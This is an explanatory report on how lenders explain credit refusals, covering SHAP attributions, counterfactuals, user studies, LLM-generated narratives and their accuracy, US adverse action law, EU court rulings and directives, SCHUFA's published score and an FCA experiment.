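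A lender can also name the factors with the largest SHAP values in order: "The main reasons were a missed payment and high card use." The applicant can read this without instructions, but it leaves out the amounts and the reference, and it puts the missed payment first even though the two values are equal. She may also think she would have had to fix both, when fixing either would have been enough.

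Slightly longer text can prevent that mistake: "Your score was 44 and you needed 70. With only one of these two problems, we would have approved you." The lender gets this by running the model on changed applications, so the text contains no SHAP values.

For the counterfactual, the natural format is a before-and-after table.

| | Your application | A version we would approve |
|---|---|---|
| Missed payment | Yes | Yes |
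| Card use | High | Low |
| Income | Low | Low |
| Score (70 needed) | 44 | 74 |

The table completely describes one way to get approved. It leaves out the other ways, how low card use has to be, and how long the result will stay valid. Because the missed payment is the same in both columns, the applicant may think it made no difference, although removing it would have raised her score by just as much.

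*Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2023) tested for this kind of over-reading in an online study with 200 participants and four kinds of explanation, including counterfactuals and feature importance. For each explanation, participants judged one statement about something it conveyed and another about something it left open. People could understand an explanation well and still read too much into it, and they were less alert to the limits of explanations that seemed easy.

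### Sliders and what-if curves

A what-if tool lets the applicant change her own data and see the new score. If she moves the card-use slider, the program runs the model and returns 74, and if she moves only the income slider, it returns 50. Unlike a SHAP value, each answer is an actual model score and doesn't depend on a reference applicant.

Researchers can also plot the prediction across a slider's whole range as a curve, called a ceteris-paribus profile, with one small chart per feature and all other features held constant. These curves don't show the effect of changing several features together. If the cut-off were 75, the applicant would need both lower card use and a higher income, so no single curve would reach the cut-off and her case would look hopeless. She could find that combination with sliders if she thought to try it.

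Neither tool shows how much each feature contributed to the refusal. A slider also lets users change their age as easily as their card use, and it doesn't account for the side effects of real actions.

### Comparing what people understand with what they like

Kaufman and colleagues ran the most informative comparison of charts. They showed 438 people, mostly without machine learning expertise, seven decisions by a model that recommends loans from five features. Each person saw one of six displays. Besides the SHAP charts and what-if curves, these included displays from LIME, ELI5 and Anchors. LIME combines a two-way bar chart with a table and a separate bar for the predicted probability. ELI5 lists the contributions in a coloured table, and Anchors gives a rule under which the model nearly always makes the same prediction. The researchers gave the displays the same feature order and contribution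 values so that they were comparing designs rather than attribution methods.

| Display | Comprehension score | Trust score |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 41.2 | 50.2 |
| SHAP waterfall | 39.7 | 52.0 |
| SHAP force | 38.7 | 45.8 |
| ELI5 | 36.3 | 51.4 |
| What-if curves | 23.9 | 58.3 |
| Anchors | 23.0 | 53.9 |

To test comprehension, the researchers asked people whether the model would approve the loan, which feature counted most and which features pushed towards yes or no. Answers about direction made up most of the total score, including 27.8 of LIME's 41.2 points. What-if curves don't show each feature's contribution, so their low score mainly means that people can't easily work out contributions from curves. If the researchers had asked whether longer working hours would get someone the loan, the curves might well have scored highest. When they made the contributions appear as the reader pointed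 at the curves, comprehension rose by 0.68 standard deviations.

People were poor judges of their own understanding. The correlation between self-reported and measured comprehension was only 0.33, so one accounts for about 11% of the variation in the other. A lender that asks customers whether its letter was clear will therefore learn little about whether they understood it.

Trust is an even worse guide. Trust was highest with the curves, and people who understood the model better tended to trust it less. The model favoured men, and the researchers' analysis suggests that better understanding lowered trust by helping people notice this. When the researchers made the display more complex in a follow-up experiment, without changing the model, people saw slightly less bias and trusted the model slightly more.

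There is less evidence on whether text or charts work better. *Evaluating graph-based explanations for AI-based recommender systems* (2024) cites an earlier study in which lay users did better with textual explanations, even though they preferred visual ones. In the 2024 study itself, people with high expertise understood text better than a graph, but non-experts showed no difference. Rago and colleagues have since compared the two formats for cancer risks.

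People often prefer short text when designers ask them what they want. Blandin worked with the British app-based bank Starling Bank to develop explanations with small focus groups, one of which had three members of the public. Participants preferred concise, plain text because they could rely on what they already knew about money instead of learning to read a chart. They accepted diagrams as an optional extra, but not when they had to decide quickly. Participants in *The explanation dialogues* (2025), a study of experts' views on explanations under EU data protection law, found the SHAP chart confusing, and one thought plain text would suit the average consumer better.

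Maathuis, Stalenhoef and colleagues (2026) present the largest set of designs in *Designing effective explainable AI*. They asked three business-loan underwriters and three car-insurance consultants to choose between pairs of designs. The designs covered feature importance, counterfactuals, similar past cases and decision rules, generally with five versions of each. One counterfactual design and one rule design came first or joint first in both groups. Four other professionals, including a compliance officer and a developer, then divided an imaginary $100 among the versions of each type. Among the similar-case designs, they gave the most money, an average of $47.50, to the one that both groups of users had ranked last.

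The users' choice of design was only weakly related to how well they felt they understood it. Choosing a design correlated at about 0.5 with rating it easy to use, but at only 0.21 and 0.24 with saying they understood it. In 10 of 24 comparisons, a person's favourite was not the design they had given the highest total rating. The rankings can't show which design works best, because there were only six participants and no comprehension test. All six were professionals who already used such systems.

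The comments are more useful than the rankings because they reveal specific misreadings. Workshop participants couldn't tell the maximum value on some scales. In one design, the boundary between outcomes was a wavy line, which people took to mean uncertainty, although the model's categories had sharp boundaries. Several designs showed only risk factors, and participants worried that users would then accept a bad result without question. The designers marked low-risk values in light blue because green could suggest approval. People generally liked seeing the original and changed cases side by side.

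### Having a language model write the explanation

Writing a good paragraph for every applicant takes time, so researchers have begun using language models to write them. Martens, Hinns and colleagues (2023) call the results XAIstories in *Tell Me a Story! Narrative-Driven XAI with Large Language Models*. For a SHAP explanation, they give GPT-4 a description of the data and of how SHAP works, the prediction and whether it was correct, and a table of the person's feature values and SHAP values. They then ask it for a plausible, fluent story of at most eight sentences about the largest values.

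More than 90% of lay respondents found these stories convincing. This is weak evidence of quality, because respondents saw the story and a list of the features but couldn't check the story against the SHAP values, which they weren't shown. The prompt also included an instruction to make the stories plausible.

In a separate survey measuring comprehension, participants played a bank employee and answered questions about loan applicants, once with a story and once with a SHAP chart. They answered correctly significantly more often with the story. One question asked them to choose the best one-sentence summary, which is presumably easier after reading prose. Another asked how changing two features would affect the decision, which SHAP values don't reliably show in any format. The result supports using stories to communicate the main reasons for a decision, but provides little evidence about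 whether they help people plan.

*ContextualSHAP* (Dwiyanti, Wibisono and Nambo, 2025) describes a similar tool for a model that predicts liver disease from blood tests, age and sex. The developer can supply plain names and descriptions for the features, the purpose of the model and the reader's level of expertise. The program sends these to ChatGPT with the SHAP values, an image of the chart and a "guard prompt", which warns that a prediction is not a diagnosis and defines the symbols on the chart. The researchers added the definitions because ChatGPT sometimes confused the average prediction with the prediction for the patient.

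Five lay people and two doctors then rated how understandable the explanations were, on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Explanation | Lay people (5) | Doctors (2) |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP chart alone | 1.55 | 3.25 |
| Chart with generic text | 2.64 | 3.9 |
| Chart with contextual text | 3.28 | 4.2 |

The ratings rise steadily, but the best lay average is barely above the neutral midpoint. If one lay person had given 5s instead of 3s, the average would have risen by 0.4. The researchers did not test whether the participants had understood correctly, and they call the experiment preliminary.

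Their sample text shows why clarity isn't enough. It attributes one patient's high level of a liver enzyme "possibly" to alcohol use, but the model has no data on drinking, and the SHAP value shows only that the enzyme raised the prediction. A patient who reads this may think the system has detected a drinking problem.

### How accurate the narration is

In the newest test, *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens, November 2026), five language models used TreeSHAP values to explain unfavourable predictions in credit, employment and education. The prompt includes the context of the data, a description of SHAP, the person's profile, the three largest SHAP values and instructions for the text. For each feature, it gives the person's value and the average or distribution among accepted people.

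Comparing an applicant's details with averages makes the text more concrete. In one narrative, an applicant learns that the requested 48-month loan is far longer than the average of about 18 months among approved applicants. But SHAP values are normally measured from an average over all applicants, so the narrative's comparison differs from the one used to calculate the SHAP value.

To score the narratives, the researchers had another language model extract each one's claims about the three features, then compared those claims with the SHAP values. They checked 100 extractions by hand and found 94 fully correct. The results on a set of German loan applications were as follows.

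| Language model | Feature values correct (%) | Directions correct (%) | Order correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.9 | 98.0 | 84.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 100 | 92.7 | 93.0 |
| Mistral Large | 90.0 | 81.0 | 72.3 |
| GPT-4o mini | 96.1 | 60.5 | 74.0 |
| Ministral 14B | 91.7 | 67.8 | 70.3 |

All five models copied most numbers correctly but made more mistakes with directions. On average, GPT-4o mini got more than one of the three directions wrong per letter. More expensive models were more accurate across the four datasets, so the risk of errors is greatest for lenders that choose a small model to save money.

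Most wrong directions were what the researchers call plausible falsehoods, where the text presents a feature that helped the applicant as a reason for the refusal. In the German data, having no checking account, no known savings and a credit history labelled "critical" all counted in applicants' favour. GPT-4o mini never described these correctly, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1 did so 80–94% of the time. An applicant who reads the false explanation might open a checking account to improve her chances, and a bank employee would see nothing odd in the explanation. The correct version sounds absurd, which could prompt the lender to ask why its model rewards a critical credit history.

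Language models also generated false reasons when the largest SHAP values did not support the prediction. For about a third of the students whom one model predicted would fail, the three largest SHAP values all pointed towards passing. Two language models then generated explanations saying that some students with no failed classes had struggled in the past.

These errors affected women more often than men. GPT-4o mini tended to name the checking account as the main reason for a refusal, whatever the SHAP values were. It identified the main reason correctly for 90% of men but only 65% of women, for whom the checking account was less often the main reason. Hiding an applicant's sex from the language model doesn't solve such problems, since the errors depend on the other data.

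Van den Bulck and colleagues found no differences in accuracy between groups for the two best models. However, when Claude Sonnet 4.6 explained law school rejections, 38% of its explanations for non-white applicants included an assurance that characteristics such as race had played no role, compared with 12% for white applicants. The explanations were limited to 250 words, and those with this assurance covered fewer of the applicant's other features.

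### Checking and correcting the text

He and Martens (2026), in *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives*, use a similar extraction step to correct narratives before anyone reads them.

1. One language model writes the narrative.
2. Another extracts the rank, direction and value that the text gives each feature.
3. Ordinary code compares these with the SHAP table and lists the mismatches.
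4. The first model rewrites the text, and the check starts again.

If the refused applicant's letter named low income as the main reason, the code would find that income ranks third in the table and send the letter back. The best combination, which used Claude Sonnet 4.5, reduced the number of unfaithful narratives by 90% after three rounds. Explingo, an earlier system by Zytek and colleagues, also separates a Narrator from a Grader, but its Grader is a language model that scores the text. Comparing numbers in code seems safer because the same mismatch always gets the same result.

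But the code only checks rank, direction and value. The remark about alcohol would pass, and so would a promise that lower card use would add 20 points, when the loan model would add 30. The method also assumes that the SHAP values are faithful to the model, so an accurate description of a wrong value would pass too. For a letter that gives two or three reasons, a fixed template avoids most of these risks and costs almost nothing. A language model is more useful when people ask questions that the lender didn't foresee.

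TalkToModel, a system by Slack and colleagues, is built for such questions. Martens and colleagues write that it interprets a question, matches it to a suitable explanation method and answers in text. The applicant can therefore choose which alternative outcome to compare with the decision, such as a cheaper loan rather than just approval.

The matching step introduces a new source of error. If the refused applicant asks, "Would a higher income help?", the program could look up the SHAP value for income and answer that low income took 6 points off her score. It could also run the model with a higher income and answer that she would score 50 and still be refused. Both answers are true, but the first might send her looking for a better-paid job when she only needed to pay down her card.

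## What lenders must tell a refused applicant

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require a lender that turns down a loan application to send the applicant an adverse action notice. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal agency, writes Regulation B and publishes an official commentary on it.

*Adverse Action... What's the Reason?*, a guide for lenders from the trade association America's Credit Unions, sets out what the notice must contain. The notice must include the lender's name, the action taken, and either the specific reasons or a statement that the applicant can ask for them. If the reasons are left out, she must ask for them within 60 days, and the lender then has 30 days to answer.

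A lender must give the specific, principal reasons for a refusal. It can't just cite its internal policies or say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. In the eight-row example, "We refused your application because it scored below 70" would be true, but it would not be a lawful statement of reasons.

### From SHAP values to reason codes

Regulation B does not mention SHAP, but a lender can use SHAP values to choose the reasons it gives for a refusal. Suppose a lender's seven-feature model gives an applicant a 56% chance of repaying. The cut-off is 70%, and the average prediction for the background data is 85%.

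**1. Compute the attributions.** The program divides the 29 points between 85 and 56 among the features.

| Feature | SHAP value | Group |
|---|---|---|
| Income | −8 | Income |
| Share of card limit used | −7 | Card use |
| Number of cards near their limit | −6 | Card use |
| Time since last missed payment | −5 | Payment record |
| Number of missed payments | −4 | Payment record |
| Recent credit applications | −3 | Credit applications |
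| Length of employment | +4 | Employment |

**2. Grouping the features.** Credit models often contain several versions of the same fact. Without grouping, income would come first, and two of the top four reasons would be about credit cards. Adding the values within each group gives −13 for card use, −9 for the payment record, −8 for income and −3 for credit applications, which moves income to third.

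Grouping features can hide a serious problem from the applicant. If one payment feature had a value of −10 and another +10, the group's total would be zero. The lender could also run the Shapley calculation with each group as a single input, which can give different totals from adding the individual values when three or more features interact.

**3. The lender ranks the groups.** Only groups that lowered the score can be reasons for the refusal, so the lender excludes employment. (If the model predicted default, the lender would look for positive values instead.) The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, the official commentary on this part of Regulation B, does not set a number of reasons but advises that more than four are unlikely to help the applicant. It also forbids leaving out any principal reason. The lender has to judge whether credit applications, at −3, lowered the score enough to be a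 principal reason.

**4. The lender turns each group into a reason code.** The CFPB publishes sample forms with standard phrases that lenders can tick, including "Delinquent past or present credit obligations with others" and "Income insufficient for amount of credit requested". These fit the payment record and income well enough, but the form has no phrase for card use. The nearest is "Excessive obligations in relation to income", but an applicant with one small, fully used card may owe very little compared with her income. The lender should instead describe card use in the form's space for other reasons.

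**5. The lender sends the notice.** It has 30 days from receiving a complete application to tell the applicant its decision. The lender normally sends the applicant the phrases but not the values of −13, −9 and −8.

An error at any of these steps can make the notice wrong, even if the SHAP values are exact. The commentary requires the reasons to "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The conditional version of SHAP is therefore risky, because it can attribute part of a prediction to a feature the model never used.

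Many refusals don't come from a model alone, and the reasons a lender must give then depend on where the application failed. If it passed the model but a loan officer turned it down, the reasons must come from the officer's review. If the score fell between approval and refusal and an officer then refused, the lender must give reasons from both the model and the review. Some lenders also refuse automatically because of, for example, a bankruptcy. They must then give the bankruptcy as the reason, and a SHAP ranking of the model's features is irrelevant.

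### Whom the lender compares the applicant with

The commentary describes two acceptable ways to choose reasons when a lender uses a credit scoring system. In both, the lender compares the applicant's points on each factor with a group average and selects the factors on which she fell furthest below that average. The group can be either applicants whose total score was at or slightly above the pass mark or all applicants.

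The choice can change the notice. In this invented scorecard, which adds up points for four factors, the pass mark is 70.

| Factor | Refused applicant | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants | Shortfall against those who just passed | Shortfall against all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment record | 10 | 14 | 30 | 4 | 20 |
| Card use | 8 | 20 | 22 | 12 | 14 |
| Income | 12 | 20 | 20 | 8 | 8 |
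| Length of employment | 14 | 17 | 16 | 3 | 2 |
| Total | 44 | 71 | 88 | 27 | 44 |

If the lender gives two reasons, the first method selects card use and income, and the second selects the payment record and card use. The payment record ranks first under the second method but third under the first because people who only just passed tend to have poor payment records too.

Because this model only adds points, the shortfalls are SHAP values with the sign reversed. The commentary's two groups are therefore two choices of reference. Choosing between them means deciding whom to compare the applicant with, a decision that every SHAP attribution requires.

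People who just passed are the better comparison group for an applicant who wants to know why she was refused rather than approved. Her shortfalls against them add up to 27 points, close to the 26 she needs, whereas the average applicant scored far more than necessary. Comparing her with all applicants shows what makes her application unusual. This may still help find errors, since an unusual entry is worth checking.

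Applying either method to a boosted-tree model takes some interpretation, because such a model doesn't assign fixed points to each factor. A lender can approximate one of them by using interventional TreeSHAP with people who just passed as the background data. Path-dependent TreeSHAP doesn't let the lender choose the background group, because it uses counts from the training data, and lenders usually have repayment records only for people they lent to. Those borrowers match neither comparison group in the commentary.

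Lenders may use another method if its results are "substantially similar" to those of either named method. The commentary doesn't define how similar the results must be, and the two named methods can disagree about which reasons to give, so lenders have a lot of freedom in choosing a method.

### What the notice leaves out

The refused applicant in the eight-row loan table might receive a notice that lists her missed payment and her card use as the reasons. Both reasons accurately reflect the model's decision, but the notice omits her score, the cut-off and how low her card use would have to be for approval.

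Regulation B doesn't require lenders to say how much change would suffice, which matters most to an applicant who wants to try again. According to the commentary, a lender need not even describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant, and may write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". Most people can guess that "length of residence" means too short, but they might guess wrongly if the notice said only "length of employment" and the model, like the one Barocas and colleagues describe, penalised people for staying in a job too long.

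An accurate reason can also baffle the applicant. The commentary's example is "age of automobile", which a lender must disclose if it was an actual reason, even if the applicant can't see what her car has to do with repaying a loan. This rule is sensible because a more natural-sounding substitute would be false, and an odd reason may be the applicant's only clue that the model relies on something questionable.

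If the lender used a credit report, a second law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, also requires it to say so. If it relied on a credit score, it must disclose the score and up to four key factors that lowered it, or five if recent credit inquiries are one of them. According to the commentary, these factors don't replace the reasons for the refusal. A credit bureau's score might be low because of card use while the lender refused because of income, so an applicant may receive two different but correct lists in one letter.

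These notices are most useful for finding errors. An applicant who has never missed a payment and reads "delinquent obligations" knows which record to check. The notices are much less useful for planning, because a list of the largest SHAP values can leave out the feature whose change would help the applicant most, as it left out card use in Shanklin and colleagues' lending example. The commentary does not settle what makes a reason "principal" when a model's features interact, so it is unclear whether card use was a "principal reason" in the legal sense.

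Lenders can design their own forms, so they may include more than the minimum, such as "We would have approved you if you had used less than 40% of your card limit and your other details had stayed the same."

### US law in December 2026

The CFPB explained in *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) that lenders must give specific reasons for a refusal even if their model is too complex for them to identify any. A lender that can't explain a model's refusals therefore can't lawfully use it to refuse people. In *Circular 2023-03* (2023), the CFPB added that ticking a phrase from the list on the sample forms is enough only if the phrase is specific and names a principal reason. For example, if a lender cut someone's credit limit because of where they shopped, "purchasing history" would probably be too vague.

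The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both circulars among the many documents the agency withdrew on 12 May 2025. The circulars only interpreted existing duties, so withdrawing them did not change the Act or the regulation.

The CFPB then amended Regulation B itself, effective 21 July 2026. According to its summary, the final rule, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)*, covers disparate impact, the discouragement of applicants and special-purpose credit programs. The law firm Cooley's summary, *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, describes the same three changes and none to adverse action notices. The commentary on the CFPB's website still requires lenders to disclose the actual reasons for a refusal. The duty therefore remains, with no exception for machine learning, although lenders have less official guidance than before on how to meet it.

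The July changes do affect what an applicant can do with the reason she is given. Disparate impact means that a neutral-looking policy disadvantages one group more than others, such as women or an ethnic minority. Under the old version of Regulation B, an applicant could challenge such a policy unless the lender had a legitimate business need that it could not reasonably meet in a less unequal way. The CFPB now says the Equal Credit Opportunity Act doesn't allow these claims. Cooley points out that lenders still may not deliberately use a neutral factor as a stand-in for a protected characteristic, and that the Fair Housing Act and state laws may still allow disparate-impact claims. A notice that lists "length of residence" doesn't show an applicant whether that factor disadvantages people like her. To find out, someone has to compare the model's decisions across many applicants.

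The Federal Reserve raised the same concern in November 2026. PYMNTS's *Fed's AI Warning Puts Banks' Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026) reports a warning by Michael Barr, a member of the Fed's board, that rent and employment records can serve as proxies for unfair lending practices. The article adds that an applicant's rights after a refusal depend on how the lender obtained her rental history. If a consumer report contributed to the refusal, the lender must name the company that supplied it, but there is no such company if she provided the records herself. The remarks did not create new duties, but they show why even an accurate reason for a refusal may need further inquiry.

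Supervision of lenders is weaker than the wording of the law. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, has issued a framework for examining how they use AI. According to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026), the campaign group Better Markets objects that the framework doesn't address the risk of models rejecting creditworthy applicants without a clear reason. It also wants a guaranteed explanation for every adverse credit decision made with AI, and independent audits of lending models. Regulation B already covers much of the first demand. Audits would add more, because an applicant can't check whether the reasons in her letter are the ones the model used.

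States can go further. In 2024, Colorado passed a law on AI in important decisions, including lending. That version would have required companies to disclose how far, and in what way, an AI system contributed to an adverse decision, and to offer a chance to correct wrong data and to appeal, with human review where technically feasible. The legislature amended the law before any of these duties applied, so lenders need to work from the amended text, which takes effect on 1 January 2027.

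### Two European rulings

Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), decisions that significantly affect a person can be fully automated only in certain cases, such as when the person has given explicit consent. The GDPR also entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved". For years, lawyers disagreed about whether this meant an explanation of the individual decision or only a general description of the system.

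A more basic difficulty was that the company calculating a score often isn't the one refusing the loan. In SCHUFA (case C-634/21), decided in December 2023, a bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, Germany's main credit bureau. When she asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score, the bureau described its method in general terms but kept the factors and their weights secret, and argued that the bank had made the decision.

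The Court of Justice of the EU ruled that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on the score. The German court had found that a poor score led to refusal in almost all cases. The judges were concerned about a gap in protection, since the bank could not explain a score it had not calculated and the bureau would otherwise not have had to. A credit bureau can therefore have to explain a score even though it does not lend money. National courts still have to decide how strongly a lender must rely on the score for the ruling to apply.

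Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22), decided in February 2025, concerned what the explanation must contain. A mobile phone company refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because the credit bureau Dun & Bradstreet had automatically assessed her as not creditworthy enough. The Court held that she was entitled to a concise, intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data to produce the result. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step in the calculation would be enough.

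The Court also suggested that a national court could find an explanation sufficiently clear if the bureau tells the person how far different data would have led to a different result. This is close to a counterfactual explanation. A bureau may also be able to satisfy a court in another way. The Court did not say how many alternatives to give, or whether they should be changes that the person can make.

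SHAP values fit this suggestion poorly, because they don't give the effect of changing a feature that interacts with others. To describe that effect, a bureau should rerun its model with the feature changed and report the new score. But unless the lender shares its cut-off, the bureau can't say whether the lender would have approved the loan.

The ruling also limits trade secrets as a defence. A bureau that believes an explanation would reveal its secrets must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs the applicant's interest in access against the bureau's interest in secrecy. National law can't impose a blanket rule that denies access whenever a trade secret is at stake. This is a reasonable compromise, because applicants rarely need the formula itself, though a judge may need it to check that the explanation is true.

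### New rights for European borrowers

The GDPR rulings don't cover applicants whose case a loan officer actually decided. The new Consumer Credit Directive, (EU) 2023/2225, covers many of them. Its rules have applied through each member state's national law since 20 November 2026. If a creditor's assessment involves automated processing of personal data, the consumer can ask for human intervention and for a clear and comprehensible explanation. The explanation must cover the logic and risks of the processing and its effect on the decision. The consumer can also give her view and ask the creditor to review the decision.

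The Directive requires the creditor to inform a consumer of a refusal without delay and, where applicable, to tell her that it used automated processing and how she can contest the result. But it has no equivalent of Regulation B's requirement to state the principal reasons for a refusal, and it doesn't explicitly require the creditor to say what change would have led to approval. It also excludes mortgages, which are the largest loans most families ever request.

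Article 86 of the EU's AI Act could fill part of that gap. It gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The organisation that used the system, such as a bank, must provide the explanation. The right covers decisions based on the output of certain high-risk systems, including most systems that assess people's creditworthiness, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful. It applies even if a human made the final decision. Because Article 86 applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right, it matters most for cases that the GDPR and the Directive miss, such as a mortgage application that a loan officer refused after consulting a model.

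The Act as adopted in 2024 set 2 August 2026 as the starting date for Article 86. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying the rules for high-risk systems of this kind until 2 December 2027 at the latest. The delay would cover the provisions that classify systems as high-risk, but not Article 86 itself. Because the right in Article 86 depends on a system being high-risk, it is of little use before those provisions apply. Applicants in 2026 therefore have a stronger claim under the GDPR or the Directive.

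The UK's rules are looser. If a lender refuses someone because of information from a credit reference agency, the Consumer Credit Act requires it to say so and identify the agency. The applicant can then check her file, but she doesn't learn which entry led to the refusal. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 rewrote the UK's GDPR rules on automated decisions, but lenders must still give people information about significant decisions made without meaningful human involvement, and let them comment on those decisions, contest them and obtain human intervention. UK courts may take the Dun & Bradstreet ruling into account but don't have to follow it. Lenders can therefore largely choose what form an explanation takes, which is one reason the Financial Conduct Authority's experiment with different forms is useful.

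### Germany's new SCHUFA score

In March 2026, a few years after going to court to keep its factors and weights secret, SCHUFA introduced a new score with a published method. The score uses twelve criteria, including payment problems, the age of a person's oldest credit card and how long they have lived at their current address. A points table shows how many points each answer earns, and SCHUFA offers the public a tool that explains the score.

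The points table avoids several of the problems with explaining a black box. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a woman has 620 points. She gets 40 points for having made three recent credit inquiries, and someone with none would get 75. She can subtract one row of the table from the other to see that she would have 655 points without the inquiries, so she doesn't need an attribution method. The 35 points she would gain are also her SHAP value for inquiries, with the sign reversed, if the reference is a person who has made none. In a model with interactions, the gain and the SHAP value can differ, as they do for card use in the eight-row table.

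Such a table comes close to what the Court suggested in the Dun & Bradstreet case, since people can use it to work out how other data would change the score. It also gives them more than a US notice, which would list "number of recent inquiries" but not the 35 points.

The table doesn't show whether 655 would be enough. SCHUFA calculates the score, but each lender sets its own cut-off and may add its own information, such as income. One lender might approve her at 640 and another refuse her at 680. For a complete explanation of a refusal, she needs the points from SCHUFA and the cut-off from the lender.

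She also can't act on every row. She can stop applying for credit and wait for old inquiries to lose their effect, but she can't make her oldest credit card older. The address criterion is worse, because moving to a cheaper flat might lower her score while making a loan easier to repay. Some actions also affect several rows, so a person who reads each row separately can miss a side effect, such as the inquiry that applying for a new card may add. The table correctly describes the score after a change, but it doesn't show whether she can make that change or what else it would affect.

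The federation of German consumer organisations, vzbv, has collected complaints about the score. Complaints are good for finding wrong entries, confusing labels and cases the designers did not foresee. They can't show how many people misunderstand the score, because people who understood it or misread it without noticing had no reason to complain. To measure that, researchers would need to test a broad sample of people on the points table, for example by asking how many points someone would lose by moving house.

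## What people understand from feature attributions in credit decisions

In February 2025, Belton and colleagues at the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) published an experiment in which 8,860 UK adults judged credit card decisions made by the researchers' small model. People who saw how the model used an applicant's data were better at naming the feature that mattered, and they felt more confident. But they were worse at noticing when the model's rule was bad.

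### Five decisions and four notices

Each participant imagined applying for a credit card, read a profile they had to treat as true, and then read the lender's message. They could accept the decision, challenge it or say they didn't know. The researchers warned them that the algorithm could make mistakes and paid them for each correct answer. Everyone saw the same five decisions in random order.

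| Decision | Applicant | Right response |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | No debt collections or late payments, income £40,000 | Accept |
| Refusal | Four debt collections, 96% of card limit used, income £21,117 | Accept |
| Refusal (wrong data) | The lender's data list a debt collection that the applicant never had | Challenge |
| Refusal (one feature decides) | One debt collection, 11% of limit used, income £180,000 | Challenge |
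| Refusal (income ignored) | One late payment, 80% of limit used, income £280,000 | Challenge |

The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of four kinds of notice. All four used tables and plain language.

- The all-data notice listed six facts about the applicant, the average for past applicants and where each fact came from. It warned that the algorithm does not always consider all of them, but didn't say which ones it had used.
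- The features notice listed only the facts that the model had used for this applicant. It labelled each one, for example as "most important", and stated whether it had raised or lowered the chance of approval.
- The combined notice added averages and sources to the features notice. It still left out the facts that the model had ignored.
- The rule notice added the model's exact rule to the combined notice. In two of the wrong refusals, the rule was to reject anyone with more than 0.5 debt collections in the past 24 months, which means one or more.

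The features notice is a rough verbal version of a feature attribution, with order and direction but no amounts.

### Who noticed the errors

The table shows the percentage of people in the all-data group who responded correctly, and how many percentage points higher or lower the other groups scored.

| Decision | All data | Features | Combined | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all five | 82% | −3 | −4 | −7 |
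| Correct approval | 96% | +1 | +1 | 0 |
| Correct refusal | 94% | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong data | 92% | +2 | +2 | 0 |
| One feature decides | 77% | −6 | −6 | −18 |
| Income ignored | 51% | −11 | −15 | −20 |

Almost everyone accepted the correct decisions, whichever notice they read. The features and combined notices helped slightly when a decision was based on wrong data. All three notices that described the model made people less likely to challenge its flawed logic, and the rule notice had the largest effect.

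The averages in the top row depend on the researchers' choice of cases. Three of the five decisions were wrong, and two of those three had flawed logic. If a lender's only mistakes were data errors, the features notice would have a slightly better average.

The features notice was identical for the wrong-data and one-feature refusals. Its single row listed one debt collection as the most important information and showed that it had lowered the chance of approval. Only the profile showed whether the debt collection was real. About 95% of readers challenged the refusal when it was not real, and about 71% did when it was real but the applicant earned £180,000. People could only tell what was wrong with each refusal by using information from outside the notice.

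A challenge is also more useful if it gives the right reason, and every notice warned that the lender would only reconsider if the applicant gave a valid one. The FCA's *Annex. Credit where credit is due* (2025) reports how often people who rightly challenged a decision picked the correct reason from a list. When the decision used wrong data, 69% did so with the all-data notice and 78–80% with the others. Multiplying these figures by the shares who challenged shows that about 63% of everyone given the all-data notice both challenged and picked the correct reason, compared with 73–75% for the other notices. The notices about the model therefore helped people correct data more than the 2-point gain in challenges suggests.

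For the refusal that ignored income, the same calculation gives about 31% with the all-data notice and 14–16% with the others. This is surprising, because only the other notices listed the information the model had considered, so only their readers could see that income wasn't included. Readers of the all-data notice had to guess from the result that the model had ignored an income of £280,000. People may find it hard to notice that a row is missing.

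The figures for the refusal based on one feature are harder to interpret. In every group, at most 19% of those who challenged it chose the intended reason, that the algorithm relied too much on one piece of information. Most said instead that the algorithm had failed to consider something important, which is also true of a model that looks only at debt collections.

### Why people challenged less when they knew more

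Belton and colleagues offer two hypotheses, which they call speculative. One is that errors are easier to spot when there is less to read. This could explain the small gain for wrong data, since the all-data notice had six rows and the others had one. But in the rule notice, which also had one row, the extra sentence stating the rule was enough to remove the gain.

Their other hypothesis is that seeing the model's logic leads people to check whether the lender followed it, when they should ask whether it makes sense. The best evidence comes from comparing the combined notice with the rule notice. Adding the rule reduced correct challenges by 12 points when one feature decided the result, by 5 when the model ignored income and by 2 when the data were wrong. The tables in the two notices were identical, so the rule itself must have caused these drops.

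This result may have a different cause from the one the researchers suggest. Someone who reads that the lender rejects everyone with a debt collection may think the rule is foolish and still expect a challenge to fail. The experiment recorded only what people chose to do, so it can't distinguish those who approved of the rule from those who thought they couldn't change it.

The gap between the all-data notice and the features notice is harder to interpret, because the notices differed in more than one way. The all-data notice put the applicant's £280,000 beside the average of £43,166. In the other groups, income appeared only in the profile, without an average. The all-data notice also warned that the algorithm might not have considered everything, which is a strong hint here because the algorithm had ignored income. Some of the 11-point gap may therefore come from what the features notice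 left out rather than what it explained. A notice that showed all six facts and marked the ones the model had used would have tested this, but no group received one.

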